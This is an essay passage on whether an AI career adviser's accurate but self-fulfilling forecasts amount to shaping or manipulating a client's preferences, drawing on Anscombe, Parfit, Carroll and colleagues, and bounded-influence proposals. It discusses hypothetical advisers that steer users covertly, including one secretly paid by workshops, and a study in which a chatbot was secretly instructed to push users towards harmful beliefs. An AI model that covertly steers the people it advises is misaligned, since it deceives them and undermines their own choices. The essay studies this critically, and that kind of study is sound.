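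No known forecast is as powerful as this, and in the experiments with television episodes, raising the prediction changed ratings only slightly. Weaker forecasts still create a weaker version of the problem. With the figures invented for Ana's case, nursing leads organ building by 24 percentage points if she hears no forecast, but by only 6 if she hears equally confident encouragement about both. If encouragement made every path certain to succeed, the lead would disappear.

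Harman argues that a person who will love either life can still choose wrongly, because the fourteen-year-old would also be glad whether or not she waited, and only waiting is reasonable. Howard agrees that two options aren't equally good just because a person would later be equally glad of either, and thinks the tie means only that people must decide on other grounds. For Ana, those might include how much of what she already cares about each life would contain, how pleasant its ordinary days would be, or what she would achieve in it.

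### Cases that pull in opposite directions

Parfit's example of an addictive drug is the best-known reason to distrust a preference that someone has created. He imagines injecting a person with the drug, after which she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without for more than an hour would be very painful. Since Parfit will always supply the drug, she will fulfil a strong desire every day for the rest of her life. *unwanted desires* (2016), an open letter to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, observes that the case is aimed at theories that measure a life by its sum of satisfied desires. Such theories imply that Parfit has made her life better, which hardly anyone believes.

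Parfit answered that a desire theorist could count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or a large part of it. The woman wants each injection, but she needn't want to live as an addict. Ana's endorsement would still count, since it is a judgement about a path. But a different drug could make the addict endorse her addiction too, so counting only global desires doesn't show that a preference's origin is harmless.

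The case may be disturbing more because the desire is empty than because an injection caused it. If the injection had instead given her an equally strong desire to play the cello, and she had cellos and teachers for life, many people would be less sure that it had done her no good. They might still think it wrong to inject her without asking.

A preference may also be suspect because it is *adaptive*. In Jon Elster's 1983 account, as Howard presents it, people unconsciously come to prefer what they can have because other options are no longer available. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The Fratellini boy's broken legs left him few careers besides clowning. He may have loved clowning for its own sake, but such love is hard to distinguish from a way of coping.

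Other cases suggest that a prediction can create something valuable. James (1896), in *The Will to Believe*, describes how friendships begin. Whether a new acquaintance comes to like you often depends on whether you meet him halfway and assume that he will. If you hold back until you have proof, he probably never will. In such cases, James wrote, "faith in a fact can help create the fact". He was defending the right to believe without sufficient evidence, not comparing the value of friendships with different origins. Even so, it would be strange to think less of a friendship because one person believed in it before it existed.

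A piano teacher can have a similar effect by telling a bored pupil that she will love the instrument one day. The pupil practises a little longer, begins to notice how her playing sounds, and eventually does love it. Most people would thank such a teacher. Ana's history could be almost the same, with the adviser as the teacher. James's example is less like Ana's, because trusting someone is part of being his friend, while hearing a forecast isn't part of building organs.

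### What might separate the cases

Three features could explain why the friendship and the piano seem fine while the drug and the broken legs do not. The person may be able to give reasons for her love that don't mention what caused it. She may still feel that love after learning the cause. And she may have kept her better options.

| Case | Has independent reasons | Survives learning the cause | Better options stayed open |
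|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's addict | No | Yes | Mostly |
| The old clown | Yes | Yes | No |
| James's friends | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| The piano pupil | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The addict lacks only independent reasons for the preference, and the clown lacked only the other options. Asking whether the preference survives learning its cause doesn't reveal either problem, because the addict already knows about the injection and the clown already knew about his legs.

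Howard's answer to Rawls relies on independent reasons, but people are good at finding them. An indoctrinated economics student can recite arguments for selfishness, and the old clown could surely have talked at length about clowning. Ana's remarks about the sound of pipes might describe things she noticed because she already believed she loved the work. Some of the best attachments also have few reasons behind them. A mother's preference for her own child's existence over a better-planned life does not depend on the child having unusual merits.

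Learning what caused a love would expose one that rests on a mistake. Suppose Ana values her work largely because she thinks the adviser saw a gift in her. If she loses her enthusiasm on learning that the adviser makes the same forecast to everyone, her enthusiasm depended on a false belief about herself. If she is unbothered and keeps working, it no longer depends on that belief. But a preference can also survive because it has become a habit, or because giving it up would be too hard. A good love may also end when its cause is revealed. A man who discovers that his closest friend first spoke to him for a bet may be too hurt to continue the friendship, though it had long since become real. Telling Ana "you love this only because you were told to" is also another announcement, and it could spoil work that she would otherwise have gone on loving.

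To tell whether better options stayed open to Ana, we have to know which lives are better, and her later preference cannot settle that if she would have loved either career. Every career also makes others harder to enter. Five years of organ building have done this to nursing, and five years of nursing would have done it to organ building. People disagree, too, about when options have narrowed. Howard argues that the parents of a deaf child can reasonably deny that deafness reduces his range of worthwhile lives, even though an unjust society makes some of those lives harder to reach. On this view, they can therefore deny that his later gladness would be adaptive.

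Elster calls a preference adaptive if someone came to hold it in response to losing the alternatives, so applying his account does not require ranking lives. The adviser spoke to Ana while nursing was still open to her, so her first enthusiasm was not adaptive. By the fifth year, some of her contentment might be, since she can no longer change course easily. The same would be true of many people who are happy in their work and never heard a forecast.

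All these tests face the objection that people don't choose the causes of their preferences. Without the forecast, Ana might have come to love the craft because her grandfather was a carpenter or her first master was kind. If an unchosen cause made a preference worthless, every preference would be worthless.

One can reply that causes produce preferences in different ways. A kind master gets an apprentice to love the work by showing her what is good about it, whereas Parfit's drug would create a craving whether or not there was anything good about the drug. A forecast can work in either way. It may have kept Ana at the bench until she could hear what makes one pipe better than another, or it may have encouraged her in a way that would have made her fond of any craft.

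However, an indiscriminate cause can start something good. Some children become lifelong friends because their school seated them alphabetically. With other surnames they would have befriended other children, but nobody thinks their friendships are worth less for that. The forecast would have worked for any craft, which is a strong objection to it as advice about which craft to choose, but a much weaker objection to the life Ana now has.

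Rosa Terlazzo defends a similar division for adaptive preferences in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017). She argues that once a transformative experience has given someone such a preference, what she now wants can be better for her, as she now is, than what she would otherwise have come to want. Even so, she might have done better, before the change, to undergo a different one. Similarly, Ana may have been wrong to choose organ building over nursing because of the forecast, and she may be equally wrong to leave it now, since she would be giving up work she loves for a life she would have loved only if she had been advised differently.

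## When forecasting becomes shaping

Ana may be right to stay in the workshop even if the adviser should not have spoken to her as it did. To judge the adviser, we need to know whether it was only making a prediction when it told her that she would love building organs, or also choosing how her life would go.

### A sentence that does more than inform

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The doctor is informing the patient, giving the nurse an order and expressing his own intention. Anscombe therefore uses "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as *estimates* of what will happen. She separates estimates from expressions of intention by how the speaker would justify them. If the doctor also says that the patient will feel sick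 afterwards, he can cite evidence from other patients, but if asked why the nurse will take the patient to the theatre, he will give a reason for operating.

The adviser can cite evidence about people like Ana, but if it has worked out the threshold curve, it has equally good evidence for forecasts of 20%, 48% and 90%, because each would come true. If Ana asks why it said 90% and not 20%, the adviser needs a reason for preferring one outcome, perhaps that it is better for people to be glad of their work. By Anscombe's test, its forecast is then partly an expression of intention. Answering "for no particular reason" would not change this, because Anscombe accepts that answer about something done intentionally. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* makes the related point that when predictions influence outcomes, practical and factual considerations become entangled and "accurate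 prediction" becomes ambiguous.

Another of Anscombe's examples suggests how an adviser's behaviour could reveal whether it is estimating a preference or pursuing an outcome. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Suppose Ana is less enthusiastic in her second year than the adviser predicted. An adviser that was only estimating would lower its forecast, as the detective would correct his list. An adviser that was pursuing an outcome might encourage her until her enthusiasm matched the forecast.

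The adviser has much less control than the doctor, who can order a nurse to move a patient. Nobody can love a craft on instruction, and one in ten clients who hear "90%" still regret the workshop. Ana is also in the position of both the patient and the nurse, since she receives the forecast and her own efforts help make it true.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An adviser or a kind workshop master can shape Ana without meaning to. Persuasion is narrower than shaping, because a persuader tries to change someone's mind and generally knows she is doing so. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

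Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "hidden influence", the covert subversion of someone's decision-making power. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Ana's inability to picture life in the workshop is such a weakness. They think the deepest harm of manipulation is to the person's autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by experiment that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

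Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for manipulation that no designer intended. They organise the competing definitions around four features:

- An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training.
- It has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is not a claim that it has a mind.
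- Its influence is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.
- *Harm* needs a comparison. On one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it.

Manipulation doesn't require falsehood. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. An accurate forecast that you will endorse something could be manipulative in the same way.

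### Four advisers with the same forecast

Suppose four advisers each tell Ana that she has a 90% chance of loving organ building, and each is right. The first doesn't consider how its forecast will affect her. The second has calculated the effect but doesn't mention it. The third has also calculated the effect, and tells her about it. The fourth chose the forecast because organ workshops pay its developers for every apprentice, and it doesn't tell her so.

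| Adviser | Incentive to influence her | Intent | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Depends on its training | No | Yes |
| Aware and silent | Depends on its training | Disputed | Yes |
| Aware and open | Depends on its training | Disputed | No |
| Paid by workshops | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unaware adviser is not manipulating anyone under definitions of manipulation that require intent, but it might be under others. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues leave intent out and ask, among other things, whether the influence bypassed rational deliberation or left the person in a faulty state of mind. The adviser's influence on Ana might qualify if she wrongly believes that it saw a gift in her. Carroll and colleagues think that dropping intent makes the definition too broad, since it would include a system that influenced someone once by chance. But an adviser can influence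 people systematically without planning anything, for example if its developers keep only the versions that score best.

The aware but silent adviser resembles a man in another of Anscombe's examples, who pumps water into a house knowing that it will poison the people inside. He says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By her definition, if that is true, he did not poison them intentionally, though she also asks whether a person can settle what he intends just by saying so. The adviser could likewise claim that it was only answering Ana's question. If so, it might not have influenced her intentionally, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account requires for manipulation. That defence would not satisfy the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Few people would call the man at the pump blameless,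 whatever he intended, and the adviser could also be responsible for its influence even if it did not manipulate Ana.

A more mechanical test, which Carroll and colleagues take from Henry Ashton, counts a result as intended if the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The silent adviser had an alternative, since it could have said 20%, and it foresaw the effect. If it also receives the five-year verdicts, it can observe the result. Whether it benefits depends on whether its developers reward it for accurate forecasts or for contented clients. Two advisers that make the same calculation and say the same words could therefore differ in whether they count as intending the result.

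Developers could look for intent in an adviser by changing how simulated clients respond. An honest forecaster would also change its forecasts, so developers would need to check which way the forecasts moved. If they lowered both levels of Ana's curve by ten points, an adviser that switched from 90% to 10% would seem to favour predictable clients, and one that switched from 90% to 80% would seem to favour contented ones.

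Carroll and colleagues would call the third adviser's open influence persuasion rather than manipulation, provided that Ana "meaningfully" assents to it. If she knows about the influence but doesn't assent, they call it coercion. That seems the wrong word when a client wishes she had never heard the forecast but can't forget it. Under another definition they cite, coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, but this client can still become a nurse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses how the European law should define manipulation, accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

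On nearly every account, the paid adviser acts wrongly if it hides the payments. If it disclosed them, its influence would no longer be hidden, but it might still leave Ana worse off. On the figures used earlier, she is six points worse off than if the adviser had recommended nursing with equal confidence, but 40 points better off than if she had entered the workshop without hearing anything.

### What developers owe the people they influence

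Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that predictive systems that steer the world create new responsibilities for developers, the organisations that deploy them, regulators and policy-makers. They complain that researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied bias and discrimination closely but largely neglected this problem.

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) describes one such responsibility for tools like COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and may itself affect whether he does. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call for *explainability-in-context*, an account of how a tool causally interacts with its social, technological and institutional setting. An ordinary explanation of Ana's forecast might mention her good ear and patience. The explanation they want would also cover what happens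 to people who hear such a forecast, and whether workshop masters treat them differently. Developers then can't be excused because their adviser was unaware of its effect, since they could have investigated it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, 2025) shows that a medical prediction model can harm patients even if its predictions prove accurate after doctors start using it. The article concludes that evaluations should focus on how a model changes treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. The developers of Ana's adviser would therefore have to compare how clients fare with and without its forecasts.

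Opinions differ on whether developers may then use the influence deliberately. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) describes a common worry that models are instruments for gaining knowledge, and that using them to steer people is a deceitful misuse. It argues instead that steering is justified under some conceivable conditions. A benefit like Ana's 40 points makes steering tempting, but it gives the adviser no reason to hide what it is doing unless the benefit depends on her not knowing.

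### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably affect what people come to want, so designers should limit the influence and not try to eliminate it. Their proposal compares a person's preferences under the AI's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation, with her preferences under a *baseline* policy. At each time *t*:

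gap(*t*) = distance between her average preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline

Designers then set two limits. The sum of the gaps over the whole period must not exceed a budget, *B*, and no single gap may exceed a maximum, *δ*.

In a simple case, only Ana's verdict in the fifth year counts, scored as 1 if she is glad and 0 if she isn't. Her average score is then her chance of endorsing the path. With silence as the baseline, the gap is the announcement effect. If the developers allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points, the adviser could announce anything from about 47% to 50% on the threshold curve. This limit rules out 20% and 90%, so 48% is the only self-consistent forecast allowed.

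Comparing averages leaves a loophole, though. Suppose the adviser tossed a coin to decide whether to tell Ana 20% or 90%. Her average chance of being glad would be 55%, only 5 points from the baseline, so the adviser would stay within the limit. Yet either forecast would move her chance by 30 or 40 points. To close the loophole, the developers would have to apply the limit to each forecast the adviser might give.

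The limit on single gaps also fails to control the speed of change, as Kanwal and Tran intend it to. It restricts only the size of the gap, so an adviser could open the whole permitted gap at once, while a slightly larger change that took five years would break the rule.

They combine bounded influence with other requirements. One is *reflective endorsement*, which means the person should not regret the result when she looks back. Ana would easily meet this requirement because the forecast helped produce her endorsement, which is partly why the limit on influence is needed. Another is *epistemic integrity*, which means the AI must not be expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. An adviser that told everyone "90%" could fail this test if its clients took the number as evidence of a special aptitude.

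### Which baseline counts

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Ana, this choice completely changes the size of the adviser's influence, even if we assume that she responds to a forecast the same way whoever makes it.

| What Ana would otherwise have heard | Her chance of being glad | Influence of the adviser's "90%" |
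|---|---|---|
| No forecast from anyone | 50% | +40 points |
| "20%" from a discouraging parent | 20% | +70 points |
| "90%" from a different AI adviser | 90% | 0 points |

The last row, where the baseline is whatever competitors would have said, is troubling if most people consult AI advisers. Suppose three advisers would each tell Ana that she has a 90% chance of loving the work. Each could truthfully say that she would have felt the same without its forecast, because she would have heard the same thing from another adviser. But if all three had stayed silent, her chance would have been 40 points lower. With this baseline, an industry can shape people's preferences even though no single company in it has a measurable influence.

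Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty about recommender systems. "Without a recommender" could mean random recommendations, posts in order of time, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study that measured one such baseline before the 2018 American election. People who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But taking some people off a platform doesn't show what would happen if nobody used it, because their friends are still on it.

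It therefore seems better to ask about both the effect of one adviser and the combined effect of all of them. *Performative power*, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, is a way to measure one adviser's effect by comparing the present market with what would happen after a specified change. A firm has more of this power if it has a strong market position, many users and customers who tend to stay. Measuring the combined effect would mean finding people who had consulted no adviser, which becomes harder as advisers become more popular.

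The silent baseline also includes the effects of earlier influences. If Ana's family had always told her that workshops were no place for women, her silent rate of 50% might already reflect their discouragement. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences result from harms such as discrimination or addiction. Using what a good careers teacher would say as the baseline avoids this problem, but somebody then has to decide what that is, and so decide in advance which influences are acceptable. The silent rate still seems the best baseline for finding out what effect a forecast had, but judging whether the adviser should have made it requires a further standard.

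### What the adviser could do instead

The adviser could say nothing about how Ana will feel. Kanwal and Tran warn that very strict rules on influence would often lead to this silence. Ana could end up much worse off as a result. Without a forecast, she might enter the workshop with a 50% chance of being glad, when she could have had a 74% chance as a nurse. Silence can also influence her choice. If she knows that the adviser usually answers such questions, she may take its refusal as bad news, or she may stay in her present job because nothing has prompted her to leave.

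The adviser could disclose the announcement effect: "About half of people like you are glad they entered the workshop if they hear no forecast. When I tell people there's a 90% chance they'll be glad, 90% of them are." Ana would then know how much of the 90% depended on hearing the forecast. The developers would need the trials described earlier to obtain these figures. The second figure might not hold for Ana after this disclosure, because it came from people who heard only the forecast, while she has also heard how the forecast affects people.

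A third practice is to present several paths, each with its own forecast. If Ana saw the silent rates side by side, 50% for organ building and 74% for nursing, she could compare how well each path fits her, which the announced rates would largely hide. But the adviser still decides which paths to list, and Ana may never think of one it leaves out. Someone who hears six careers discussed evenly may also start any of them with less conviction than someone who heard one praised, so the rates could change.

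The adviser might instead describe the work without predicting that Ana will love it. It could tell her about the hours spent filing metal, the pay, how many apprentices leave, and what it is like to hear a finished pipe, and leave the judgement to her. But the adviser must still choose what to mention and how to phrase it. Kanwal and Tran recall an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard about survival rates than about death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Ana could likewise favour the apprenticeship more if she hears that "six in ten apprentices finish" than if she hears that "four in ten drop out". She also can't tell from a description how she would feel, which is the problem that made her ask.

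Finally, the adviser could ask Ana which kinds of influence she accepts. Carroll and colleagues think that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. They suggest that platforms ask users how much time they would like to spend there next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Ana might ask for plain comparisons while she is choosing and encouragement once she has started.

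This respects her wishes better than guessing would, but it takes effort. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, notes that settings people choose for themselves are potentially more transparent than a system's inferences. Such settings also put people with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. Companies may have a financial interest in ignoring the answers. Ana may also struggle to keep the two stages separate, because hearing "74%" for nursing during the comparison could already encourage her.

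For someone who has not yet chosen, the best of these practices seems to be presenting several paths with their silent rates and plainly stating the announcement effect. This gives her the most information about fit and hides the least. The main drawback is that finding the numbers takes years of trials. Until the numbers exist, an adviser could at least say that it doesn't know how much its own forecast matters.

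### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people in the United States who sought advice from a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to push everyone towards a harmful belief about the topic they had chosen, such as managing money. For about half the participants, an interface called DISARM displayed a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled suspect passages and explained the tactics and hidden motives behind them.

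| | No disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's belief (100-point scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in its good intentions (7-point scale) | 5.02 | 3.51 |

Disclosure reduced the shift by 78%. The true reduction may be larger, because the system offered people topics they had rated low on belief and confidence. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so part of the shift in both groups may not have been caused by the chatbot.

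People's intention to act on the advice fell less than their trust in the chatbot did. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier findings that disclosure can fail or backfire. People may give biased advice too much weight, feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, or recognise manipulation and carry on as before.

These results apply only loosely to an honest adviser. The interface showed people that the chatbot was working against them, which is a good reason to resist it. Ana would learn only that encouragement tends to help, and she may welcome that. The study also measured beliefs right after a short conversation, not how people felt about years of work. The interface got its information from the chatbot's own plans. When the researchers asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text, its answers hardly matched those of human judges, so disclosure may depend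 on the adviser to report on itself.

Developers could test an honest disclosure by dividing people who had already accepted a place into three groups. One would hear no forecast, another would hear "90%", and the third would hear "90%" with an explanation of the announcement effect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take at least 100 people in each of the last two groups, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

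If the third group did as well as the second, the adviser could be open with Ana without reducing the benefit to her. If the third group did no better than the first, the encouragement would work only on people who didn't know how it worked. An adviser that kept quiet to preserve the benefit would then closely fit the description of hidden influence, even if its only aim was to help her.
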